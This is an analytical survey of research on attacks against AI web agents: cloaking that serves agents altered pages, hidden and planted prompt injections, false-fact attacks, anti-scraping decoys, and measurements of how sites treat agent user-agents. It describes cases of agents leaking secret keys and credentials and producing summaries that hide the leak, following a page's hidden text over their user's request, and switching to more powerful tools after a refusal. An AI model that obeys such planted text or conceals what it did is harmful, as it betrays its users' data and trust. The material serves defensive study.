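The script can also record behaviour. To compare the two kinds of clue, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven agents made about 1,000 visits each. They included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The team trained classifiers to classify new visits as coming from a person or one of the seven agents.

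The average F1 score was 82% with browser fingerprints alone and above 99% with behaviour alone. The students typed slowly and unevenly, while several agents pasted their text or filled in a whole field at once. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the next thing to click, without moving across the page.

Those scores are for tasks the classifier had already seen. On a task left out of its training, behaviour alone scored only 63% to 80%, and adding the fingerprint brought this back to at least 93%. The human sample was also narrow. People who navigate by keyboard or with a screen reader also make few pointer movements, so a site that relied on this clue might mistake them for agents.

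The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy with both kinds of clue, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. But a server has to choose the first page before the visitor has done anything, so a supplier who relied on behaviour could falsify only the later pages, or alter the first one by script after it had opened. A server can identify a plain page fetcher only by its name, its network address and the technical traits of its request.

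Some widely available tools recognise much less than this. Wang and colleagues switched on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan, and six of the seven agents still finished their tasks. The controls stopped only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so they probably worked because Manus identifies itself.

### Which model is behind the agent

A site that has detected an agent can also try to identify which model it runs on. This helps an attacker because models have different weaknesses, as their widely varying results on MCP Security Bench showed.

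Lugoloobi and colleagues, who logged 14 models' actions on Wikipedia and Amazon, found large differences in how recognisable the models were.

| Model | Questions on Wikipedia | Shopping on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 82% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 71% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 71% |
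| Average of all 14 models | 79% | 74% |

*F1 scores for identifying selected models, on two of the study's four sets of tasks.*

The averages on the other two sets were 75% and 73%, so the 96% in the paper's abstract is for a model that was unusually easy to recognise. A model's ability had little effect on how easily it was recognised. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly and UI-TARS the fewest, but UI-TARS was much easier to recognise.

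The classifier identified the models mainly by their timing, especially how long they paused and how much the pauses varied. Random delays hid this pattern only until the classifier was retrained, after which it relied more on where the models clicked and which keys they pressed.

The team also tried to make four models browse alike by giving them the same written procedure for searching and checking products. This cut the classifier's average score from 92% to 44%, where guessing would give about 25%. But when the classifier was trained on sessions that followed the procedure, it scored 96%. Both disguises therefore fail against a site that can collect examples of disguised agents.

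Retraining took about three seconds. Gathering the original sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in API fees, which a serious attacker could afford.

The supplier would still face some practical limits. The average score was only 27% after ten recorded events, such as clicks and keypresses, and took 100 events to reach 72%, so a short visit to a recall page would reveal little. Classifiers trained on one website and tested on the other scored only 26% and 30%, so the supplier would need sessions from its own site. Lugoloobi and colleagues only observed the agents and did not test whether a page tailored to a particular model would fool it more often.

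### A documentation site with a second version

Zychlinski, a researcher at JFrog, served agents a different page in a test on an internal website with documentation for an API. People who opened the site saw the documentation. If a script on the server classified the visitor as an agent, the server sent a page with a request for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. An agent that supplied the key then received the real documentation, so it could finish its task and the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

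Zychlinski tested the attack on three models from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in Cursor, a programming tool whose agent can run commands on the user's machine. The paper reports that the attack "succeeded in all cases" but doesn't give the number of runs, so the success rate can't be estimated.

The agents' compliance is still notable because the page openly explained how to find the key, which should have made it more suspicious. But the test had no comparison in which everyone received the page with the request, so the agents might have handed over the key just as readily without cloaking. Cloaking mattered because a person who checked the site would have found only ordinary documentation.

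Zychlinski proposes, among other defences, that agents vary their declared names and browser details to blend in with human visitors. This could defeat a rule that checks only for known names. It would be less effective against sites that analyse behaviour, since Wang and colleagues could distinguish agents even when their browser fingerprints were identical.

### A false biography and an altered résumé

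*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests in which SPLX, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, gave agents false information on websites it had built. The information contained no instructions, so a careful model had no planted request to refuse.

The first demonstration was a portfolio site for an invented designer in Portland, Oregon, called Zerphina Quortane. People saw a normal biography and samples of work. When the User-Agent belonged to an AI reader, the server sent a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed invented project failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations. According to SPLX, neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected an inconsistency or tried to verify the source.

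This was easy because the designer did not exist, so there were no employers, clients or news articles to contradict the profile. An agent that researched a well-known person would probably find other sources, though it might not believe them over the person's own website. The test is more worrying for people with a small public record, whose own site may be the main source about them.

For the second test, SPLX wrote a job advertisement, a set of evaluation criteria and five fictional résumés, each on its own page. Only the résumé of a candidate called Natalie Carter had a separate version for AI readers, with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. Atlas scored the candidates from the web pages. The researchers then downloaded the versions that people saw and had the same model score those files.

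| Candidate | Pages served to Atlas | Pages that people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

*Scores out of 100. Only Carter's résumé differed between the two sets.*

Carter went from last place to first. The source of the résumés also changed between the two runs, from web pages to local files. However, the other four scores stayed the same, which suggests that the altered résumé made the difference. SPLX reports no repeat runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

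A human recruiter who received the inflated résumé might also have put Carter first, so the model's judgement was not really at fault. However, a recruiter who doubts a claim can reopen the page and find the same text, whereas Carter's AI-only version leaves no public record.

Both tests relied on the declared name, which limits how far the results extend. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Atlas triggered none of Cloudflare's rules for known AI visitors. One possible reason for the difference is that Atlas is easier to recognise in the "retrieval mode" that SPLX tested than when it clicks through a site like a person, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

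The demonstrations by Zychlinski and SPLX show that a site can deceive an agent this way with simple server rules. Both companies sell security products, and they built the test sites themselves, so the tests don't show how often real sites do this, which would require measuring the live web. The tests used products and models from 2025, and a newer model may well refuse to hand over a secret key. There is less reason to expect it to reject the false biography, because a good decoy need not contain anything that a more capable model would find suspicious.

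### Site owners who use the same techniques as protection

Some people who mislead an agent don't want to harm its user. Publishers pay to produce pages, and an AI product that answers from those pages may send them no visitors. Heavy scraping also slows a site down for everyone else. Some agents are hostile, and a company whose network is under attack has no duty to give the intruder accurate information.

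A robots.txt file can ask AI systems not to retrieve a page, but they often do so anyway. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that robots.txt prevented retrieval of real web pages in 52.4% of cases with ordinary GPT-4 models and 22.7% with OpenAI's reasoning models. It never prevented retrieval of pages about invented people.

Some site owners therefore set traps. AI Labyrinth, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, leads suspected scrapers through a maze of AI-generated pages instead of blocking them. According to an article from United Nations University, tarpits, a similar trap for crawlers, can also catch legitimate visitors such as search engines, which makes the site harder to find. Critics quoted in the article also object to the wasted energy.

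Deception is easiest to justify against intruders. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, developed 15 techniques against AI agents that break into computer networks. Some disguise valuable files or lead the agent into endless loops. Others plant bait that exposes any agent that takes it. The defences protected all 11 test machines, which were practice targets of the kind used in hacking contests. A legitimate agent, such as one making purchases, has little reason to explore a company's internal network, so these decoys should seldom mislead it.

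*WebCloak*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, protects images from scrapers by scrambling the page's code differently for each session. A script in the visitor's browser restores the images. The page also contains text that people do not see, such as a false notice that an image is only a placeholder. WebCloak sends protected pages to everyone and relies on software and people reading them differently, so it does not have to recognise agents.

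Li and colleagues tested three kinds of scraper on saved copies of 237 pages from 50 popular websites. On average, the scrapers collected between 54% and 63% of the images without the WebCloak defence and none with it. The often-repeated drop from 88.7% to zero comes from 27 pages that the team chose because they were especially easy to scrape. Even when the team explained the defence to the scrapers and told them to ignore its hidden warnings, they collected no more than 1.6% of the images.

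WebCloak had a modest effect on human visitors. On five test pages, the largest item took between 1.0 and 4.5 seconds longer to appear, depending on the computer and browser. Most of the 35 people in a user study noticed no difference. But WebCloak also puts misleading text in the images' written descriptions, which screen readers read aloud, so a blind visitor could hear that an image is still loading when it has already loaded. Measurements of a page's appearance would not detect this.

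Zhong and colleagues use hidden text alone. Their protected pages contain instructions for an AI reader to refuse to discuss the page, reveal only certain facts, or send the user to another address. A simple privacy notice worked in 2.5% of attempts, and the improved instructions worked in 88.6%. With GPT-4o, the instructions always worked when placed at the top of the page's code, but in only 15% of attempts when placed in the middle and 5% at the bottom.

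Users could often override the site's hidden instructions by insisting. On one hosting service, GPT-4o kept refusing in only 34.5% of cases after the user told it to ignore the site's policy. Stricter instructions, which repeated the rules and ruled out exceptions, raised this to 90.1%. In effect, the model followed the site's hidden text over its own user's explicit request. This is indirect prompt injection whatever the site owner's motive, and a model trained to resist hostile injections would probably ignore protective ones too.

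### When an honest agent receives the decoy

Wang's classifier separates agents from people but does not identify an agent's purpose, and the other defences cannot distinguish a scraper from a buyer's assistant either. WebCloak stopped three tools, including Browser Use, which is also one of the ordinary browsing agents in the study by Wang and colleagues. If the recall notice includes a photograph showing where to find the production year, a protected page could hide it from the purchasing agent as effectively as from a scraper.

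The damage depends on what the agent learns about the protection. If hidden text makes the agent refuse and send the buyer to the supplier's website, the buyer loses a little time and then reads the notice. Partial masking is more dangerous. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, models followed instructions to reveal only selected facts in at least 81% of attempts wherever the team could measure it. An owner who allowed agents to repeat only a part's name and dimensions might unintentionally make them leave out the recall. The team acknowledges that others could adapt its method to mislead users or conceal malicious content.

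Protecting text can also make an agent unreliable without causing it to refuse. *Out of Sight* (2026) describes a method that leaves text readable to people but causes information to be lost when an agent condenses the text to save space in its context. The method lowered accuracy by 59.7% in workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agents, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Someone who uses such an assistant to read technical documentation could get a wrong answer from a page that looks clear on the screen.

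A crawler that obeys robots.txt might avoid some traps, if the site owner places them only in areas that the file closes to automated visitors. Robots.txt protects people less when they send an assistant to a page themselves, because the assistant may not follow the file on such visits.

Sites can limit scraping in gentler ways. Cloudflare's *How to prevent web scraping* recommends capping the number of requests from each address, which limits the volume of copying and should not affect an agent that opens only two pages. A site that wants no agents can return a clear refusal, such as a 403, which the buyer's agent can report so that the buyer can open the page in a browser. Even a refusal is hard to justify for safety notices, since the supplier presumably wants every customer to read them.

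If many honest sites served agents protective decoys, dishonest suppliers would also benefit, just as routine blocking makes deliberate refusals harder to spot. A supplier that had removed a recall notice from the version agents see could blame its anti-scraping software, and anyone who found the difference would have to examine what had changed before accusing the supplier.

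## Tests of agents on pages that contain planted instructions or false facts

The cloaking demonstrations all required control of a server. An attacker who can only post a customer review has to show everyone the same text and hope that people overlook it or can't see it. Researchers have tested many attacks of this kind with planted instructions, but far fewer with planted falsehoods.

### Why a model may obey a page

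Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the model retrieves. Early research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built with GPT-4. If the planted text gave the model a false claim to promote, the model could, with little direction, run further searches for supporting evidence.

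The attack works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next from all of it. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But this is a learned tendency, and page text can still influence the model's next action. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data, and it has to interpret a page's text to be useful.

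*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has less. The purchasing agent can place orders and a stranger who writes a review can't, so the stranger tries to use the agent's authority.

### Text that people cannot see

Planted text can be hidden from people. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers. Five were placed where an ordinary visitor would not see them, and the sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, emailing private configuration files to an outside address, and telling the user that a £52 subscription was free.

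Four of the six instructions, including the visible note, reached the model as ordinary text. A text extractor keeps the words in a page's code but ignores the style rules that tell a browser how to display them, so it keeps words that are white on a white background, hidden, or shrunk to a single pixel. The extractor left out the other two instructions, which were in a code comment and an image's written description. Other software may keep such text. The system Lan and colleagues tested, for instance, passed comments on to the model.

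Saxton then asked about the bins by three routes, one of which led to an agent that could write files, run commands and send email. Each reply gave the right price and collection days and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, agents and sent mail, and confirmed that none of the instructions had been carried out. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one page on one person's system, and any wary reader would have refused several of the instructions. Saxton does not rely on it, because the next page will have different wording.

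### Web agents that obeyed

Older agents did much worse. *Mind the Web*, published in June 2025, tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, on a travel website built for the study. The researchers posted comments and images there, as any visitor could, then gave the agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. The comments presented the attacker's instructions as help with the task. One agent joined a video call with the user's camera on because it had read in a comment that this would improve its summary. Another read that the page was only a layout test, and gave its user a summary about New York instead of summarising the page's real content.

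The researchers tested the attacks on Browser Use, an open-source agent, running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model and attack, and between 80% and 100% succeeded. They sometimes reworded an instruction slightly to suit a particular model, so these rates partly reflect tuning.

Operator, which OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks, was harder to misuse. It often asked the user before acting, but less often when the user had told it to handle a task without supervision. It was also less likely to raise a warning when a comment made a recommendation than when a comment gave an order. The researchers give no counts for either observation.

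Lan and colleagues measured what an agent sent over the network rather than what it told the user. They put a secret key in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the key to the attacker's server, placed in its title, description, main text or link text. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary gave no sign of the leak.

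In half of the runs, the agent was asked to send the key in one piece, and it contacted the server in 238 of those 240 runs. In the other half, it was asked to split the key into four pieces and send them separately, which makes the leak harder for a network filter to spot. It contacted the server in 185 of these 240 runs, including any in which only some of the pieces arrived.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The agent ran on one small model from 2024, its standing instructions had no warning about web pages, and the key was in plain view. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about current products. The finding about the summaries is more likely to apply to them, because an agent can write a good summary whatever else it has done.

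In a June 2026 demonstration, the security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and plugins that people could install at the time, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the test page contained a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. Once an agent accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the game directed it to copy text from another page, which was in fact the user's work code repository. All six agents copied login credentials (harmless test data) and sent them to the attacker. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, that Anthropic's attempted fix failed and that Perplexity closed the report without acting.

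### What a robustness score counts

Developers now publish scores for their models' resistance to such attacks, and recent scores are high. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, which arrives through web pages and documents. Indirect attacks therefore still succeeded in nearly 3% of cases, far more often than direct ones.

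In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder, citing the card, reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and also gives results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that allows the attacker 15 attempts.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. According to VentureBeat, the system card for the older Opus 4.6 gives separate results for single and repeated attempts, and for different kinds of task.

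| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
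| Claude Mythos 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

*The Opus 4.6 tests and the Gray Swan benchmark use different attacks, so only rows from the same test are comparable.*

The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate, because the attempts were not independent. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 17.8% and n at 200, that is practically 100%, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The attacker apparently failed at every attempt in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. For the same reason, a single-attempt rate for Opus 5 can't be calculated from its many-attempt rate of 2.0%.

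The relevant rate depends on the attacker. A fake review gets roughly one attempt at each agent that reads it, but many agents may read it. If 2% of them obeyed, the review would mislead about twenty of every thousand. Before posting the review, an attacker can also pay for access to the same model and rewrite the text until it works. Anthropic imitates this when it tests its browser extension, using an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective.

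Tests with a fixed set of attacks can miss what a determined person would find. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in which its programming agent Claude Code works without asking permission for each step. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent, and the attack worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

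Rehberger's page did not tell the agent to do anything harmful. The server refused the agent's normal page request, so the agent decided on its own to retry with a command-line tool, which returned an archive of files. The agent declined to run a program it found inside and wrote its own script, but that script loaded one of the attacker's files. The two results don't contradict each other, because a test of whether agents obey planted instructions does not cover an attack that has none. Rehberger used the refused request to push the agent towards a more powerful tool, which resembles how other agents switched to broad tools after narrow ones failed.

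A perfect score may also reflect weak attacks. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and gains from such a finding, but if it is right, a perfect score for that model on another benchmark reflects the weakness of the benchmark's attacks as much as the model's resistance to them.

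### Why a false warning worked where false data failed

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, compared attacks through web pages with attacks through files of standing work procedures and emails that seemed to come from a colleague. They built 120 test cases for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers with access to their files and email. Each case put the agent in a realistic job, such as treasury work or clinic administration, with dozens of files and several named colleagues.

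The agent handled up to 64 user requests and encountered the hostile text at around the 46th. An attack counted as a success only if the agent fully completed the harmful action, such as putting a secret value into an email draft. The researchers ran every case three times and recorded the majority result, so an attack that worked only once counted as a failure.

| Model | Web page | Email | Procedure file |
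|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

*Attack success rates in OpenClaw, with 40 cases for each route.*

Web pages were the least effective route against every model, averaging 43% across the five in the table. The paper's average is lower, at 38.4%, because it counts Sonnet 4.6 three times, once for each agent program it was tested in. Sonnet's rate for web pages varied with the program and was 20.0% in OpenClaw and 33.3% in Nanobot, a lighter alternative.

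The results also varied with the kind of harm. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or destroyed files, by any route, but it disclosed protected data in 65% of the cases designed to extract it. GPT-5.1 forwarded credentials and destroyed files in about 60% of the cases designed to cause each. These models are all older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, whose rates on the same cases could be much lower.

Wei and colleagues needed 23 designs before they had a web attack that worked reliably enough. The first twelve were increasingly polished pages showing wrong data, such as a slightly altered account number. None deceived any model, because the agents had the right values in the user's own files and used those instead. The next three designs offered a script to "correct" the files, which the agents also rejected. With seven more, the researchers tried to get the agent to use altered files without noticing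 the changes, and the results varied by model.

The 23rd design warned that the agent's value, though correct, had become dangerous to use, for instance because regulators had frozen the account, and offered a replacement. Comparing values had protected the agents from the first twelve pages but did not protect them here. The account number in the warning matched the one in the user's files, so checking the files would seem to confirm that the warning was relevant, but it could not show whether the account was frozen. An agent that takes care to avoid harm also has a reason to act on such a warning, because ignoring a true one would be a serious mistake.

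Only severe warnings worked, and agents became suspicious when every page showed one at once. Gemini accepted the false notice about a frozen account and used the attacker's number, while Sonnet resisted it at every level of severity. The 23 designs came from trial and error, and several things changed between versions, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

The first twelve pages failed against agents that had a trusted local copy of the facts, so their failure offers little reassurance about the recall check. The buyer's agent visits the supplier's site because it has no record of recalls. A dishonest competitor could also copy the successful design by publishing a notice that the supplier's brake part is unsafe and naming its own part as the approved replacement.

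### False facts without instructions

Wei and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6 on three warning pages that looked alike but were worded differently, in a scenario about a computer system failure. Two of the pages contained an instruction to update a record. Sonnet compared them with its other sources and refused both times. In one refusal, it called the text a prompt injection attack but still repeated the planted value. The third page contained no instruction, only a statement that a technical identifier did not match the one on the live system. Sonnet accepted this and included it in a report for a vice-president as a problem that blocked further work.

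The paper concludes that orders trigger the model's defences and statements bypass them. Three pages are weak evidence for such a general rule, and the twelve designs the agents rejected count against it, since they too consisted mostly of statements. A narrower conclusion fits both results better. The agents distrusted orders from a page and claims that contradicted something they could look up. They were most likely to accept a false statement when it suited the task and nothing else in their files disproved it.

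Like PoisonedRAG's false passages, such a statement contains no instructions for a detector to find. The agent's actions also look normal. The harmful step follows from the user's request, since someone who asks for a report on a failure wants to hear about mismatched identifiers.

Saxton's page, for example, stated the price as £52 but also asked AI readers to say that the bin subscription was free, and the agents recognised the request as suspicious. If the page had just given the price as zero, there would have been no request to recognise, and an agent with no other source would probably have told its user that the subscription was free.

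Agents look for agreement between sources, but an attacker can fake it. In one of Wei and colleagues' email attacks, a message from a trusted colleague gave a fraudulent bank routing number. The agent compared the number with five other records, found that they all contradicted it, and flagged likely payment fraud. The researchers then planted the false number in five places, including meeting notes, an audit record and a list of payees. This time the agent found that its sources agreed, and it accepted the number.

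That version gave the attacker far more access than the benchmark's rule of one route per attack. On the open web, however, anyone can easily do the equivalent by publishing the same claim on several sites. An agent that counts five agreeing pages may not detect that one person wrote them all.

These experiments measure how often false facts succeed less well than the injection benchmarks measure how often instructions do. Wei's overall rates combine false statements with orders and altered files, and the comparison of wording is too small to estimate a rate. A proper test would present the same falsehood once as a statement and once as an instruction, across many topics, and count how often the agent's answer changed. It would also need a version in which the agent could find the truth elsewhere.

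### Planted text that outlasts the page

An agent's context, including any planted sentence, normally disappears when a session ends. But many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes that the software loads into later sessions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection could persist by getting the model to copy it into such a store. If several applications share the store, the injection can spread to the others.

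An agent may save a false fact as a useful finding even if nothing on the page tells it to. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the fake review about production years and notes that the recall covers only older parts. When the buyer orders another brake part the next month, the agent loads its note, sees that it has already dealt with the question and doesn't open the recall page. Unless the software stored the source with the note, the claim now looks like the agent's own conclusion rather than something a stranger wrote in a review.

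The ClawSafety tests measured a shorter-lived version of this within a single session. The agent read the hostile text between its 46th and 48th requests, and the user asked for reports, emails and checklists from the 49th to the 64th. The harm could therefore come more than a dozen requests after the agent read the page, and the five models' average of 43% for web pages includes this delayed harm.

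Long sessions also made agents more vulnerable. On eight financial cases, Wei and colleagues varied conversation length from 10 to 64 requests. The attack success rate rose from 50.0% to 77.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 75.0% to 95.0% for GPT-5.1, with most of the increase in the first 40 requests. The researchers suggest that an agent absorbs a team's habits and relationships as it works, and becomes more willing to follow text that fits them. The sample is small, and the agents did not carry notes between sessions.

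Persistence across sessions would also make mistakes harder to correct. If the supplier noticed the fake review and deleted it, agents that visited the page later would read only the true notice, but the buyer's agent would still have its note.

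## Measurements of what websites send to agents

The experiments show how agents respond to bad pages, but they don't measure how often real websites send agents such pages. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested pages from the web's most popular sites, identifying themselves sometimes as an AI agent and sometimes as a browser, and compared the responses.

### Comparing copies of a page that keeps changing

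Like Wu and Davison in their 2005 study of search-engine cloaking, the team had to allow for pages that change by themselves. The text of two browser copies differed on 7.2% of sites. An agent's copy differed from a browser's copy on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites, depending on the agent's name, so this simple comparison gives almost no evidence about how sites treat agents.

To solve this, the team placed the agent requests between browser requests. For each page, a program sent a request with Chrome's User-Agent, then requests with 15 other User-Agents in random order, and finally another with Chrome's. It also sent a third Chrome request at a random point in the sequence, which took one or two minutes in total. Every request imitated Chrome's other technical traits, so in nearly all cases only the User-Agent differed.

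To compare two copies, the program splits the main text of each into overlapping five-word sequences. The dissimilarity, δ, is the share of all these sequences that appear in only one of the copies. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. If A is the agent's copy and B₁ and B₂ are the first and last browser copies, then

displacement = min[δ(B₁, A), δ(B₂, A)] − δ(B₁, B₂)

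The last term subtracts the page's own variation. In an invented example, two browser copies of a product page differ by 0.04, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.30 and 0.28. The displacement is 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24, well above the study's threshold of 0.05, so the page counts as altered. On a busy news page, the browser copies might differ by 0.25, and the agent's copy might differ from them by 0.27 and 0.26. The displacement is 0.01, so the page doesn't count as altered, even though the agent's copy differs from the browser copies about as much as in the first example.

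A second measure counts the words that appear only in the agent's copy, which helps catch short insertions such as a hidden instruction. The third Chrome request tests the whole procedure for false alarms, since the site should treat it like the other two. The method wrongly reported a difference on 0.9% of sites. The team also planted changes in copies of 40 articles, and the method found 97% of the changes.

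### Which names sites refuse

Many of the 10,000 most popular domains don't serve web pages, and some refused requests even from Chrome. After merging duplicates, such as one search engine's national addresses, the team had complete results for 4,705 sites.

| Name the client gave | Refused | Altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
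| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

*Share of sites that treated each name differently from Chrome. The names ending in "User" belong to fetchers that open a page when a user asks a question. GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data.*

Sites refused a fake Googlebot about as often as a fake ChatGPT-User, so hostility to AI can't fully explain the refusals. All these requests came from IP addresses that no AI company or search engine publishes as its own, which gives sites good reason to distrust any that claim to come from a well-known bot. Sites refused the unknown research bot, which didn't impersonate anyone, much less often.

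Two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, stand in front of 49% of the sites but produced 75% of the refusals. Behind Akamai, 45% of sites refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, which looks like a general filter against automated visitors. Behind Cloudflare, the figures were 27% and 0.9%, which looks more like a blocklist of named bots. A change to either company's default settings could therefore quickly open or close a large part of the popular web to agents.

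The client's software also affects whether a site refuses it. On 1,028 sites where the team tried more combinations, 10.4% refused a simple page fetcher even when it identified itself as Chrome, and 19.3% refused a full browser that identified itself as ChatGPT-User. A site that can recognise automated software doesn't necessarily turn it away. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) points out that earlier studies counted sites with detection scripts, which gives little indication of how many of them block a visitor or change the page.

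The 21.2% was also measured only on popular sites and from a university network. On a smaller sample of homepages, ChatGPT-User's refusal rate was 16.0% from a home connection and 11.9% from a data centre. Among sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, where a supplier of lift parts is more likely to be, only 7.8% to 10.9% refused the three on-demand fetchers.

Among the popular sites, software documentation sites refused the on-demand fetchers least often, at about 12%, compared with 29% for online shops and 26% for government sites. Refusals by government sites could hinder the recall check, because the regulator's register, the purchasing agent's best independent source, is probably on one. Trying again later would seldom help, since 98.6% of the refusals recurred after four or five days.

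### When the agent can prove its identity

The team couldn't send requests from an AI company's own network, so it asked Anthropic's deployed fetcher to open 326 web addresses. Of these, 180 had refused the team's own client when it identified itself as Claude-User. The fetcher uses the same name but connects from an IP address that Anthropic publishes.

Claude's fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the unverified copy. The fetcher declined another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. On 60 pages that sites had sent to the unverified copy, it succeeded 95% of the time. Sites evidently made most of the refusals because the copy couldn't prove its identity, not because they were blocking Claude. Chen and colleagues tested only this fetcher, so other companies' fetchers may do better or worse.

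By the earlier formula, a failed fetch is stronger evidence of a recall when the purchasing agent uses a verified fetcher. Suppose again that 10% of parts are under recall and that a supplier with a recall always blocks the notice. If 17.7% of the other suppliers refuse an unverified Claude client, a refusal raises the probability of a recall from 10% to about 39%. The verified fetcher misses 23% of the pages that refuse the unverified copy and 5% of the rest, or about 8% overall, so a failed fetch raises the probability to about 58%. The 58% figure is a rough estimate from a small sample.

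Developers whose agents don't run on a company's network have a strong reason to disguise them as browsers. On the university network, 61% of the refusals a simple client received under an AI name disappeared when the same client identified itself as Chrome. A developer who runs an open-source agent and identifies it honestly loses access to those pages, at least until signed identities become common enough to replace published addresses.

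### Refusals that robots.txt does not announce

A site's robots.txt file is a poor guide to what happens when an agent requests a page. Researchers have often used these files to estimate how open the web is to AI, because anyone can download them. Of the refusals to on-demand fetchers, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow those fetchers. Among the sites that did disallow a fetcher, 62% served it anyway.

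Some owners may not know what their site refuses, because a CDN can block a list of agent names by default without the owner having to decide or record anything. Owners don't always control robots.txt either. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists lacked the technical knowledge or the control over their sites to use them.

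Unannounced refusals are therefore ordinary for an agent and give little reason for suspicion, but they are usually visible. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, 82% of refusals were 403 responses, a signalled failure that models report fairly honestly. Another 7% were timeouts, and 3.9% were demands for payment.

### Pages written for agents

Sites altered content much less often than they refused requests, and most of the alterations had little to do with AI. Depending on the AI name used, 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered content, but 2.9% also did so for the unknown bot, typically by sending a shorter or simpler page to anything that wasn't a browser. AI names raised the rate by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Some of the extra alterations were helpful, because certain sites run a page's scripts in advance for known crawlers that can't run them.

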